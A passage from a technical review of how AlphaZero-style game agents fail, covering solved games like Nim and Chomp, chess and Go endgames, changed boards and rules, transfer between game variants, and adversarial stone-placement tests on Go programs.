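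The first row is the best evidence, because the researchers tested every legal position in that game. The share of positions with errors above 3 also fell in that game, from about 4% to 0.6%. Each remedy helped on its own, and the combination helped most. The new method learned to play the 4×4 game about as fast as AlphaZero did, and it learned Connect Four faster.

The other rows favour VISA-VIS, because only AlphaZero's failures entered the test. A fairer comparison would include another AlphaZero network, trained from a new random start, or would repeat the search for failures against VISA-VIS and count them. Three AlphaZero networks shared the 4×4 errors, so a fourth would probably share many of them, and selection alone is unlikely to explain the improvement there. But the 55% reduction is less impressive than it sounds, because a network that always answered 0 would do better than VISA-VIS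 on these sets. Its error would be exactly 1, since every selected position is a win or a loss (a draw cannot produce an error above 1).

The extra AlphaZero agent trained from random legal positions made almost no large value errors in noughts and crosses, so the network was big enough to learn the right values once it saw the positions. VISA cannot supply all these positions, because it adds only mirror images and other symmetric versions of positions the agent has already visited. The random-start agent had the most accurate values but higher misalignment than ordinary AlphaZero. Grupen and colleagues take this as a sign that accuracy and consistency differ. But their measure also penalises decisive policies, which may explain both this result and part of the fall in misalignment under VISA-VIS.

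### Nim and the problem of parity

*Impartial Games* names the two standards used in these tests. A *champion* gets the best possible result from the starting position, often by steering the game into positions it knows. An *expert* makes the best move in every legal position. Self-play trains champions, and the paper uses Nim to test how much expertise they also gain. Nim has a simple exact solution but is surprisingly hard for AlphaZero.

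Nim starts with several heaps of counters. The players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Suppose the heaps have 3, 4 and 5 counters. To find the winning move, write each number in binary:

| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The player to move is losing if every column contains an even number of 1s, and winning otherwise. Here the twos column has a single 1, so the player to move is winning. The only winning move is to take two counters from the heap of 3, which leaves heaps of 1, 4 and 5 and makes every column even. Any reply makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. For instance, if the opponent removes the whole heap of 5, the first player cuts the heap of 4 down to 1. The opponent then takes one of the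 two remaining counters, and the first player takes the last.

*Parity* (whether a count is odd or even) is hard for neural networks to learn from examples. A Go board with part of it covered still gives a fair idea of who is ahead, but covering one heap in a large game of Nim removes almost all information about who is winning. A network that has learned most of the pattern may therefore do no better than one that has learned none of it.

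The researchers trained AlphaZero-style agents to play Nim with five, six and seven heaps, starting with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 and adding heaps of 11 and 13. These games have 3,840, 46,080 and 645,120 positions, far fewer than chess. The value network learned to pick the winning side in about 90% of all five-heap positions. On random samples of 10,000 positions, it was right a little over 60% of the time with six heaps and about 50% with seven, no better than chance. With seven heaps, the policy's top-ranked move was also hardly better than a random one. Yet the seven-heap agent's Elo rating against its own earlier versions rose for some 420 rounds of training before levelling off, so it got better at beating them while learning almost nothing about Nim in general.

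Even the five-heap agent makes serious mistakes. In the starting position, its policy gives the winning move a probability of 97.9%. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the last heap, but the policy gives 97.4% to taking eight. The value network correctly rates the position after taking eight as lost for the agent, but the search still did not find the winning move in more than 4 million simulations. Judging by the published percentages, the winning move received one visit in the first 65,536 simulations and about nine in the whole search. The value network probably misjudged the position after the winning move, since a good evaluation on the first visit would have made the search visit that move more often right away.

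Two control experiments tested whether parity was the cause. In the first, the researchers replaced the five-heap network with lookup tables, which store a separate answer for each position, so they need no general rule. The tables reached about 80% accuracy, and their policy was right about twice as often as the network's, but their value estimates were no better. In the second, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy under this rule is to take one counter at a time, which the agent learned within ten rounds of training.

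The first control is good evidence that the network's policy was part of the problem. The second mainly shows that the program worked, because the changed game removes parity but is also far easier. The researchers also used only one type of network, which takes the heaps as an ordered sequence even though their order doesn't matter in Nim. They acknowledge that a more suitable network might do better.

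### Later tests on Connect Four and Chomp

*AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, a 2026 study, compares AlphaZero's moves with exact solutions in two other games, Connect Four and Chomp. In Chomp, players take turns removing a square from a board, along with everything below and to its right. The player who has to take the top-left square loses.

In the games examined, AlphaZero made the correct move from every winning position on square boards. But square Chomp has a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the poisoned corner, which leaves one row and one column of equal length, then copies each of the opponent's moves in the other line. An agent can win every game this way having learned very little about other positions. On rectangular boards, where this strategy fails, AlphaZero's moves matched the solution 61% of the time on a 9×10 board and 47%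 on a 10×11 board, and its first move was wrong in all 120 games.

In Connect Four, the agent matched the solver on 79% of moves in full games but only 59% in positions that the researchers reached by random moves, though they tested just 56 such positions. These figures understate how well it played, because a slow win counts as a mistake when a faster one exists. This scoring rule does not explain the opening, where the agent often went wrong on the first or second move. Only the centre column wins from the empty board, so any other first move gives up the win.

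The study then tried two remedies. Showing the network several recent positions instead of one, an idea from earlier work on Nim, did not help in rectangular Chomp. Adding a training term that rewards the solver's moves raised agreement in full games to 95% on the 9×10 Chomp board, 100% on the 10×11 board, and 85% in Connect Four. The Chomp result suggests that the network can represent the right policy, but that self-play did not supply good enough targets. Memorisation may also have contributed to the improvement, since a 9×10 board allows only about 92,000 Chomp positions. The second remedy requires a solver, so it is useful for diagnosis but not for unsolved games.

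### Chess endgames

Chess as a whole is unsolved, but endgame tablebases list the result of perfect play for every position with up to seven pieces, counting the kings. An ordinary chess engine plays strong moves but cannot guarantee that they are correct, as *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains, whereas a tablebase plays perfectly by looking up the answer. Tablebase positions are a good test for an engine like Leela Chess Zero because they arise in real games and a competent amateur can solve many of them.

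Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Leela on every position in nine endgames with three or four pieces, leaving out positions in which all moves lead to the same result. They counted a move as a mistake only if it turned a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss, so a slow win was good enough. They used a weak network from early in training, rated 1,717, and a strong one rated 3,062. The six four-piece endgames contain 20.6 million test positions, and adding up the mistakes in all of them gives these error rates:

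| | Network alone | With 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Weak network | 10.0% | 0.83% |
| Strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% |

Training and search both work very well in these endgames. The strong network with search made no mistakes with three pieces and 714 with four, or about one in 29,000 positions. But this means a program of superhuman strength still makes mistakes in some of the simplest endgames in chess. In a few positions, a small search replaced the policy's correct move with a wrong one.

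The averages also hide higher error rates in some less common kinds of position. With king and queen against king and rook, the side to move usually wins, and only 3.4% of the test positions are draws. Without search, the strong network made mistakes in 2% of those draws but in only 0.15% of the wins. Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, the thesis behind the paper, found something similar when she grouped positions by the number of moves to mate. The network's error rate depended more on the size of the group than on the distance to mate, and smaller groups had higher error rates. This fits the noughts and crosses results, where errors were concentrated in rarely visited states, but the link is indirect because Haque counted positions in the tablebase, not in Leela's training games.

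More pieces make the task harder. The thesis also covers king, queen and rook against king and queen, an endgame with over 200 million positions. *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, a later talk by the same group (Haque, Husna and colleagues, 2024), reports that draws were much harder for Leela than wins in a 1% sample of these positions, and that more search again helped considerably.

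*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) repeated the test with a different version of Leela and compared it with Stockfish. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish. Bishop and knight against a pawn was especially difficult, and Leela made mistakes in more than 3% of both the winning and the drawn positions. Both engines made far fewer mistakes when they searched up to 400 nodes.

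Some of the failures occur in positions that should be easy to win. With a queen and rook against a lone pawn, Leela's network gave up the win in 1.14% of the winning positions. White was attacking the pawn in half of those mistakes and in 58% of the positions that Leela played correctly, so there is no sign that an attacked pawn made mistakes more likely. A link is much more plausible for Stockfish, because White was attacking the pawn in 87% of its mistakes, compared with 57.5% of its correct moves.

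The two studies disagree about how often Leela's network fails. In the four endgames with two pieces a side that both studies cover, the error rates in the 2023 study are about 4 to 33 times those in the other. Sadmine and colleagues matched the two engines at an Elo rating of 2,850, which may have meant using a weaker Leela, and the two studies' sets of positions were not identical. The rates therefore apply to the particular networks and settings tested, not to Leela in general. They are also several years old, and the newer network that Monroe and colleagues built for Leela is much stronger without search.

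### Go endgames

Go has no tablebases, because positions do not get simpler as the board fills up. Near the end, however, the board can split into separate areas where play in one does not affect the others. A solver can then work out each area exactly and combine the results. Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver in *Analysing KataGo* to test KataGo on 22 published endgame problems, all of which White wins by half a point with perfect play.

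KataGo's strong network chose a winning move in 58% of the problems on its own and in 74% with 100 visits. Many of the problems have only one or two winning moves. On 126 easier positions from games that the solver had played out perfectly, the success rates were 94% and 98%. But a player has to find a winning move every turn, so small error rates add up over a game. When KataGo took over the winning side against the solver in 120 of these easier positions, it won 109 games, while the solver won all 120 from the same side.

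The problems come from a book on the mathematics of Go endgames, and the margin is the smallest possible. But KataGo failed even in some simple cases, often by capturing stones when a quieter move was worth slightly more. These errors are less severe than the blunders that an adversary can provoke.

### Families of positions that training never contained

In some positions, a short program can find the correct moves without solving the game. In Gomoku, where the first player to get five stones in a row wins, a player whose opponent threatens to complete five must stop it immediately or lose, and a program can list every move that does so. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *When Search Teaches Style* to test AlphaZero agents on 9×9 Gomoku and full-size Go. In the Go positions, the agent had to capture a group with one liberty (empty adjacent point) left, or rescue its own. The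 program that listed the correct moves was separate from the one that influenced training, and it accepted every valid defence.

Splitting positions at random may put mirror images of training positions in the test set. Li and colleagues therefore grouped positions into families, treating rotations and reflections as the same, and kept each family in one set only. One group of test positions had new examples of the kinds of threat seen in training. Another had shapes that occurred in no training family, such as rows of four with a gap, threats in the corner and several threats at once. The researchers fixed their hypotheses in advance and opened the final test set only once.

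The experiment tested whether a network would learn from tactical help given during training. Some agents trained with a module that identified urgent moves for the search, and others trained without it. The researchers then switched the module off and gave every agent 32 simulations per move. In the final test, agents trained with the module defended correctly 26.3% of the time in Gomoku and 33.8% in Go, compared with 13.8% and 0.6% for agents trained without it.

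In a separate Gomoku test, little of this carried over to new shapes. On familiar kinds of threat, the guided agent found 47 of 271 defences and the unguided agent found none, a difference of 17.3 percentage points. On the new shapes, the guided agent found 67 of 1,500 and the unguided agent 48, a difference of only 1.3 points, which could be chance. With the module switched back on, every agent solved 1,461 of the 1,500. A test of the complete system would have suggested that training had taught the agents a general rule, when nearly all of their success came from the module.

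All these agents were weak. The Go agents had played only about 1,300 training games each, and the comparison between familiar and new shapes comes from a single training run in Gomoku, so the percentages are weak evidence about KataGo. The method is easier to transfer, because it needs only the rules of the game. However, it checks less than a solver does, since a move that stops an immediate threat may still lose later.

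## What happens when the board, the map or the rules change?

An agent can also fail when the board, the map or the rules differ from those in training. To test this, researchers train an agent on one configuration and freeze its network. They then give the search the correct rules of a different configuration and let the agent play with no further training. Since the search has the right rules, a failure comes from the network's guidance, or from a search budget too small to overcome it. (Agents that learn their own model of the rules can also get the rules wrong.)

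A search without a network is a useful control, alongside a second agent trained on the new configuration. It has no training that could be out of date, so comparing the original agent with it shows whether the old network helps or harms the search. The result also depends on whether the network's input includes the change, because a network that doesn't receive the new layout can only repeat its old predictions.

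### One blocked square

Tan and Motani (2022) ran this test in *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, using a two-player game on a 7×7 board with a brick blocking one square. A player wins by getting four pieces in a row, and if the board fills up before anyone does, the player who moved second wins. Wherever the brick is, the player who moves first can force a win by building a row of three with both ends open, so they lose only if they make a mistake.

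The researchers trained AlphaZero for two weeks with the brick in the centre, then moved the brick one square diagonally. AlphaZero, playing first against a minimax program, won all 100 games on the training layout and lost all 100 on the new one. The result was the same whether AlphaZero used no search, 100 simulations per move or 1,000.

The network receives the brick's position as an input, but this input never changed during training. The network therefore had no examples from which to learn what a brick does, and it could do just as well by treating the centre as a square where nobody ever plays.

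The new layout was an unusually bad one for the agent. Tan and Motani also tested all 49 positions of the brick, with ten games on each, and trained two more agents that met two or three layouts in training. These are the shares of games that each agent won when playing first:

| Layouts in training | 100 simulations | 1,000 simulations |
|---|---|---|
| One | 28.4% | 74.3% |
| Two | 62.4% | 84.7% |
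| Three | 90.4% | 98.6% |

More search and more training layouts both help, and they work best together. Searching ten times as much helped the agent trained on one layout a great deal on average, though it made no difference on the layout in the first test. Training on three layouts helped more than the extra search did and added no time during play, while the extra search raised the time per move from 6 seconds to 55.

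The agents with two and three training layouts also won all 100 games on the layout where the original agent had lost. However, the three-layout agent had in effect already trained on this layout, because one of its training layouts was the mirror image and the training data included reflected copies of every game. Reflection adds only a few layouts, so it cannot explain the 90.4% over the whole board.

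### How many games did the agents really play?

The scores of 100–0 and 0–100 may represent very few different games. Without search, AlphaZero has no random element, and neither does the minimax program unless it breaks ties at random, so the two may have repeated one game 100 times. With search, the games varied at least somewhat, because 28.4% of 490 games is 139 wins, and ten identical games on each of the 49 layouts would have given a multiple of ten. Even so, the number of independent results is probably closer to 49 than to 490. Most of the differences in the table are too large to be due to chance in the games, but each row comes from a single trained network, and another training run might give different figures.

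The results for plain Monte Carlo tree search are harder to accept. This control has no network and evaluates positions by playing random moves to the end of the game. The published scores in five pairings involving it were 70–30, 15–85, 70–30, 9–91 and 51–49 on both layouts. Even if moving the brick made no difference to the true winning chances, five independent pairs of 100-game matches would all agree exactly only about once in 600,000 attempts. The scores for the two layouts therefore probably don't come from separate sets of random games. Plain search should still cope with a moved brick, since it has learned nothing about the old layout, but these figures are poor evidence that it does.

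Tan and Motani conclude that minimax generalises better than AlphaZero. Their minimax program looks only two moves ahead, then scores the board using a human expert's table of values for every pattern of pieces in a line of four squares. These values are sensible wherever the brick is. The program's success shows that the game is easy for a player with the right general rule, but a human expert supplied that rule, so the comparison is not between two learning methods.

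### Why a closed door traps the search

In Tamassia and Böhmer's maze experiments, the network had even less information. The agent had to get from the top left corner of a grid to the bottom right, passing through a gap in each of two walls. Each gap was on the left (L) or the right (R), which gave four mazes: LR, RL, LL and RR. The researchers trained agents on LR and RL and tested each on the other layouts. The network's only input was the agent's coordinates. It therefore gave each square the same value and move probabilities in every maze, and the agent could detect a moved gap only through search.

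Suppose the agent is standing next to a wall where there used to be a gap. Walking into the wall leaves it where it is, with no penalty except the lost time. The search adds this outcome to its tree as a new node, which the network evaluates as if the gap were still open. If the network values the square at 0.60 and the discount factor is 0.95, one bump is worth 0.57 and two in a row are worth 0.54. The estimate falls only because of discounting, and the agent never receives a signal that the way is blocked.

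Walking away looks worse. In the old maze, each step away from the gap made the goal one step more distant, so the network values each square about 5% less than the one before. The step itself costs another 5%. A line of play that walks k steps away is therefore worth

$$0.95^{k}\times 0.95^{k}\times 0.60 = 0.95^{2k}\times 0.60$$

which is exactly what the search expects from bumping into the wall 2k times. If the new gap is seven squares away, walking to it looks as good as 14 bumps in a row, and both are worth 0.29. Before the search has a reason to go that far, it has a huge number of other sequences to try, made up of bumps and short walks back and forth, and all of them look better. A budget of 64 simulations, which the agents had in training, runs out long before that.

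### Extra-Deep Planning

Tamassia and Böhmer's remedy, Extra-Deep Planning, leaves the network unchanged and makes three changes to the search:

1. It sets the exploration constant to zero, so that the search always follows the move with the highest mean value. The prior then no longer influences this choice.
2. It keeps the relevant part of the search tree after each real step, instead of starting again from nothing. If several branches lead to the agent's new position, it keeps the deepest.
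3. It blocks loops. If a move leads to a square that is already on the current path, the search removes the move from the tree.

Greedy search can help on a changed map, even though the change seems to call for more exploration, because it follows one line of moves deeply enough to reveal that it fails. A search that spreads its budget over many moves checks each of them only briefly, so wrong estimates hardly change. Loop blocking then makes each failure informative. A bump leaves the agent on the same square, so the search removes that move after the first bump, and every simulation has to continue into squares that are new to its path.

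The full method came close to the best possible return in every test maze, even with a small budget. Standard AlphaZero did worst when both gaps had moved, from LR to RL or the reverse, and larger budgets barely helped it. Replacing its prior with uniform exploration improved its results in some mazes where only one gap had moved, such as LL and RR after training on LR, but it remained far behind the full method. The comparison was fair to the standard agent because the researchers tuned its exploration constant on the test mazes. The agent did best with values of 0 or 0.1, below the 0.5 used in training.

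The researchers also undid the three changes one at a time, in the two mazes with both gaps moved. Without loop blocking, the return fell to almost zero at every budget. Removing tree reuse lowered the return considerably, and restoring exploration lowered it less, but both effects shrank as the budget grew. In another test, the agent built a tree of 512 nodes from a position in front of a closed gap. Without loop blocking, the search stayed in the corner and never went past the wall. With loop blocking, it reached the goal several times and used most of its remaining budget in that direction.

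These results are clear, and with ten networks and ten runs of each, they have much stronger statistical support than those for Brick Tic-Tac-Toe. But the mazes are tiny and deterministic, the search has complete information about them, and they change only once, before the test starts. Breadth-first search, which never expands the same square twice, would solve them after visiting at most 64 squares. Tamassia and Böhmer note that tree reuse could do harm in an environment that keeps changing, because the old tree would contain outdated results. In continuous spaces, where the agent almost never returns to exactly the same state, the designer would have to choose how close two states must be to count as a loop.

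The most important of the three changes, blocking loops, also helps little in many board games. In Brick Tic-Tac-Toe, each move adds a piece and no piece leaves the board, so no position can repeat within a game and there are no loops to block. If the network misjudges the new layout, something else has to outweigh its error.

### Weighing old values against a new search

Pettet, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search*, keep the old network out of the search tree altogether. Their agent runs a plain tree search with an up-to-date model of the environment, which gives an average return Ḡ for each action. Only then does it add the values Q₀ that a network learned before the change. It picks the action

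$$\arg\max_a\;\left[\alpha\,Q_0(s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,\bar G(s,a)\right]$$

where α is between 0 and 1. At α = 1 the agent relies on the old values alone, and at α = 0 on the search alone. In AlphaZero, a wrong prior can keep the search from examining a good action. Here it cannot, because the two estimates meet only at the end. To choose α, the agent tries several values in quick simulations of the new environment, which took about 80 seconds in the experiments.

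If the old values are wrong by at most ε and the search by at most δ, the combined estimate, which gives the old values weight α, is wrong by at most αε + (1 − α)δ. The agent is certain to choose the best action if this error is no more than half the gap in value between the best and second-best actions in the new environment. For example, with α = 0.5, ε = 0.2 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.15, so a gap of 0.3 is enough.

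The difficulty is knowing ε. Pettet and colleagues prove that

$$\varepsilon\le\frac{\gamma\,\eta R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where R is the largest possible reward and η measures how much the probabilities of the next state have changed, added up over all next states. As they acknowledge, the bound is loose. One of their tasks is Frozen Lake, in which the agent crosses slippery ice on a grid. If the agent used to move as intended every time and now does so only a third of the time, sliding to either side otherwise, η is 4/3. With R = 1 and the discount factor of 0.99 from the experiments, the bound is 13,200, on a task where the return is never more than 1.

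They also offer a version of the guarantee that an agent could check during use. It replaces the unknown new gap with the gap under the old values plus 2ε. This version is wrong because its proof uses an upper limit on the new gap where it needs a lower one. At α = 1 its condition always holds, which would mean that an outdated policy always chooses the best action. The correct lower limit is the old gap minus 2ε. This is positive only when the old best action is certain to still be the best, so a guarantee based on it covers only the states where the old policy works without help.

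The case for the method therefore rests on experiments. Pettet and colleagues changed four standard tasks and compared the combination with a network trained before the change, a plain search and AlphaZero. In Cart-pole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. In Cliff Walking it crosses a grid beside a cliff, and in Lunar Lander it lands a spacecraft. Some of the results were:

| Task and change | Old network | Plain search | AlphaZero | Combination |
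|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, no change | 2,500 | 846 | 2,403 | 2,500 |
| Cart-pole, gravity 9.8 → 50 | 22 | 779 | 1,920 | 2,500 |
| Cart-pole, pole mass 0.1 → 1.2 | 1,250 | 803 | 2,093 | 1,716 |
| Frozen Lake, one move in three as intended | 0.12 | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| Cliff Walking, slip setting 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.70 |
| Lunar Lander, no wind | 256 | −77 | −286 | 256 |
| Lunar Lander, wind 20 | 113 | −119 | −253 | 113 |

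The combination does best in most rows, but for different reasons. With stronger gravity, it beats both of its parts by a wide margin, so the old values and the new search both contribute. It scores the same as the plain search in Cliff Walking and the same as the old network in Lunar Lander, so in those two it benefits from relying on the better part. AlphaZero scores highest with the heavier pole. Its low scores in Lunar Lander don't show how it handles change, because it was already failing without wind.

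The Frozen Lake row is the best evidence that an outdated network can be worse than none. AlphaZero and the plain search had the same correct model of the ice, but AlphaZero scored 0.11 and the plain search 0.87. In Cart-pole with stronger gravity, AlphaZero scored higher than the plain search, so its old network still helped, even though a different network trained on the same task fails almost completely without search.

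The method is meant to cover the time until a retrained network is ready. Updating AlphaZero for the new conditions took almost nine hours, but updating the simpler network took only about seven minutes, so on tasks this small the agent would not have to wait long. When Pettet and colleagues gave the search a slightly wrong value for gravity, the combination still beat AlphaZero in most settings.

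### From small boards to large ones

A standard AlphaZero network cannot run on a board of a different size from the one it was built for, because its last layers have a fixed number of inputs and outputs. Researchers have solved this in two ways. One is a fully convolutional network, which applies the same small filters everywhere on the board, produces move probabilities square by square, and condenses the board into a fixed-length summary for the value estimate. The other is a graph network, which treats squares as points and passes information along the links between them, so the number of squares can vary.

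In *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants* (2021), Soemers, Mella and colleagues used the first design on variants of nine board games. They trained one agent per variant for 20 hours, then tested it on the other variants of the same game without further training. Its opponent was the agent trained on the test variant. Both agents used 800 simulations per move, and each pairing played 300 games.

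| Trained on | Tested on | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, 9×9 | Hex, 19×19 | 100% |
| Hex, 19×19 | Hex, 9×9 | 0% |
| Gomoku, 9×9 | Gomoku, 19×19 | 18.7% |
| Gomoku, 13×13 | Gomoku, 19×19 | 62.0% |
| Breakthrough, 8×8 square | Breakthrough, 10×10 square | 77.0% |
| Breakthrough, 8×8 square | Breakthrough, size-8 hexagon | 1.0% |
| Broken Line, five in a line | Broken Line, six in a line | 49.7% |
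| Hex, 11×11 | Hex, 11×11, goal reversed | 0% |

In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. An agent that had never trained on a 19×19 board beat the specialist in every game, but the specialist was probably very weak. Games on large boards take longer and each network evaluation requires more computation, so the specialist completed less training in the same 20 hours. The win rate therefore depends on the opponent's strength as well as on how much knowledge carried over. *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, a 2024 summary of the group's later work, covers 150 pairs of variants, each tested in both directions. It again reports many successful transfers and some in which the earlier training did harm.

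In *Train on Small, Play the Large*, Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv (2021) trained the same graph-based agent for three days, once on Othello boards of up to 8×8 and once directly on the 16×16 board. Both versions then played a simple hand-written program on the 16×16 board. The agent trained on small boards scored 85% and the other 32%. In Gomoku on a 17×17 board, the scores were 80% and 34%. When computing time is short, an agent can evidently learn more about a large board from many quick games on a small board than from a few slow games on the large one.

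On a 16×16 Othello board, the same agent scored 54% against an AlphaZero player that had trained on that board for about ten times as long. It scored 84% on a 20×20 board, and it won every game of Gomoku on 17×17 and 19×19 boards. These results somewhat overstate its strength, because the researchers had limited resources and had to give AlphaZero a shallower network than usual. They also describe their 19×19 Gomoku player as poor.

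Knowledge also carries over better when local patterns decide the game. Ben-Assayag and El-Yaniv tested a version of their agent that took its move probabilities only from smaller pieces of the board. Against the same AlphaZero players, it scored 55% in Gomoku on the 17×17 board but only 5% in Othello on the 16×16 board. A row of five looks the same on any board, but a move in Othello can flip pieces along a line across the whole board.

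Chess is harder to resize because the size of the board changes how useful the pieces are. Rigaux and Kashima (2024), in *Enhancing Chess Reinforcement Learning with Graph Representation*, trained an agent on a 5×5 version of chess and tested it on the full board. It reached an Elo rating of 807 in a pool whose average was set at about 1,000, so it was playing purposefully but not well. In one published game, it seemed to undervalue a knight, which the researchers suggest is because knights have too little room on a 5×5 board. After 100 rounds of further training on the full board, its rating rose to 1,876. A smaller network of the same type, trained only on the full board, was about as strong after a similar amount of full-board training, so starting on the small board brought no clear lasting advantage. The researchers trained each network only once.

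### When the goal changes

Prior training hurts an agent most when the goal of the game changes. In the reversed version of Hex, the player who connects the two sides loses. The agent trained on ordinary Hex lost all 300 games of this version, although its search applied the new rule and would have scored a finished connection as a loss. On an 11×11 board, most simulations stop long before the game ends, so the search still relies on value estimates from the old game. Transfers between different games also mostly failed, with a few exceptions. For example, an agent trained on Minishogi, a small version of shogi, won 97% of its games of full shogi against an agent trained on the full game.

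Agents moved to a new game usually recover with more training on it, but not always. Soemers and colleagues gave every transferred agent another 20 hours on its new game, then played it again against the agent that had started that game from random parameters. Many transferred agents matched or beat their opponents, but they had trained for twice as long in total. Some agents first trained on Diagonal Hex, in which only diagonal links count as connections, still lost most of their games of ordinary Hex. They had trained on Hex for as long as their opponents, so their earlier training had left them worse off than a random start. The researchers suggest that the value estimates may be partly to blame, because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

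## How can mistakes be found when the right answer is unknown?

No solver can handle a full-size Go board or a chess middlegame, and no human plays well enough to check a superhuman agent's moves. Software testers call this the oracle problem, where nobody can say what a program's output should have been. Researchers get around it either by comparing the agent with a larger search and asking human players to confirm the mistakes, or by running the agent on several related positions and looking for outputs that contradict each other.

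### Adding stones that should not matter

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) checked four Go programs against a larger search. The programs were KataGo, Leela Zero (not Leela Chess Zero), ELF OpenGo and CGI. The researchers took positions from real games, added one or two stones that should make no difference, and tested whether the program's judgement changed.

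The examiner in this test was KataGo's strongest network, running 800 simulations per position. The researchers also wanted a much weaker *verifier*, such as a human amateur, to be able to recognise each mistake. This requirement excludes positions that are difficult for everyone.

They call an added stone *meaningless* if it has no more effect than passing. Let V(s) be the examiner's estimate of the winning chances of the player to move, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let F(s, a) be the position after adding stone a with the same player still to move. The stone is meaningless if

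$$|V(s)-V(F(s,a))|\le 0.1$$

Most such stones lie inside territory that already firmly belongs to one player, and the researchers allowed only those. When they added one black stone and one white stone, each had to be meaningless on its own, and the pair could change V by at most 0.1.

The added stones might also cause the examiner to misjudge positions, especially when KataGo itself is the program under test. The researchers therefore had the examiner also search the position reached by playing the original board's best move on the altered board, and keep the higher of the two evaluations.

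A *value attack* succeeds if the tested program's value estimate, v, is within 0.15 of V on the original board but at least 0.5 away from V on the altered board. A *policy attack* succeeds if the program chooses a sound move on the original board but, on the altered board, chooses a move that lowers the winning chances by at least 0.5. The first move must also be good on the altered board, and the second must be bad on the original board, so that a human can compare the two moves directly.

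In one position from an AlphaGo Zero self-play game, Black can kill a large white group by playing at E1, and KataGo finds the move. The researchers added one stone at B19 and another at P1, both on the edge of the board. With 50 simulations, KataGo then played E11, which saved four black stones but let the much larger white group live. Its prior for E1 had fallen so low that the search did not discover how good the move was.

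### How one inequality removes most of the work

A single game offers about 600,000 altered positions on average, and the examiner needs 800 simulations for each one it evaluates. The network under test needs only one evaluation. Lan and colleagues used this difference in cost to discard most candidates before the examiner saw them. For a value attack to succeed on an altered position s′, the network must be wrong by at least 0.5 there, and the examiner's evaluation may differ by at most 0.1 between the two boards. By the triangle inequality, the network's value for s′ must then be at least 0.4 away from the examiner's value for the original board:

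$$|v(s')-V(s)|\ge 0.5-0.1=0.4$$

The examiner has to compute V(s) only once for each original position, so checking a candidate against this bound takes one network evaluation.

Suppose V(s) is 0.80 and the network gives s′ a value of 0.55, a gap of 0.25. For the candidate to succeed, the examiner's value for s′ would have to lie between 0.70 and 0.90. The network could then be wrong by at most 0.35, which is too small an error for the candidate to succeed. If the network instead gives s′ a value of 0.30, the gap is 0.50 and the examiner has to check the candidate. This filter removes more than 99% of candidates and never discards a successful one. In the value attack on KataGo, the search used an average of 6,152 network evaluations and 68 examiner evaluations per game, which made it about 80 times as fast as sending every candidate to the examiner.

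### Stronger play without more reliable values

The researchers attacked the networks of all four programs, without search, on 99 games between professionals, between AI programs, and between the two. They counted a game as a success if they found at least one failure in it. These are the results with up to two added stones, together with the average number of network evaluations the attack used:

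| Program | Value attack | Evaluations | Policy attack | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo | 100% | 6,152 | 92% | 128,228 |
| Leela Zero | 98% | 37,533 | 97% | 17,218 |
| ELF OpenGo | 100% | 11,108 | 97% | 16,387 |
| CGI | 100% | 40 | 96% | 16,495 |

KataGo is the strongest of the four programs and wins more than 99% of its games against Leela Zero, yet its value estimates were easier to attack than those of Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo. CGI and ELF OpenGo are about equally strong, but the attack on CGI's values needed 40 evaluations, compared with more than 11,000 for ELF OpenGo. The programs ranked in the same order when the researchers required an error of 0.7 instead of 0.5.

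The set-up may exaggerate KataGo's weakness a little. The researchers left out positions where KataGo's network and search disagreed, so KataGo started from a correct value in every remaining position. The other programs were already wrong in some of these positions, so the attack had fewer positions to start from. But this cannot explain the gap between CGI and ELF OpenGo.

Lan and colleagues report that stronger programs did have more robust policies. The evidence is mostly that KataGo was the hardest to mislead. The other three programs have similar results in the table, and when the chosen move had to be worse by at least 0.7, the attack succeeded more often against Leela Zero (93%) than against the weaker ELF OpenGo (88%).

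The success rate also depended on the choice of games, and was lowest for games in which AlphaGo Master, an earlier DeepMind program, beat human champions. The researchers suspected that one-sided games contain few positions in which a single mistake changes the winner. To test this, they made KataGo play a smaller version of itself that had only 5 simulations per move. The one-stone policy attack on KataGo's network failed in all 20 of these games. It succeeded more often as they gave the weaker side more search.

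### Adding search

To see how far search protects an agent, the researchers attacked KataGo with different search budgets on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games:

| Simulations | Value attack, one stone | Value attack, up to two | Policy attack, one stone | Policy attack, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 100% | 100% | 84% | 100% |
| 5 | 89% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 89% | 95% | 95% | 100% |
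| 25 | 84% | 89% | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 53% | 58% | 21% | 68% |

The two-stone policy attack succeeded in every game with up to 25 simulations, and in 13 of 19 games with 50 (68%, 95% interval 43% to 87%). The paper's abstract gives 58% as the share of games in which KataGo plays a losing move, but in the detailed results that figure is for the value attack. The one-stone policy attack worked better against 5 simulations than against the network alone, but by only three games.

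Fifty simulations per move is a small number for KataGo. The success rates fell so quickly between 25 and 50 simulations that much larger searches would probably correct many of these mistakes, but the experiment did not test searches that large.

### What the human players confirmed

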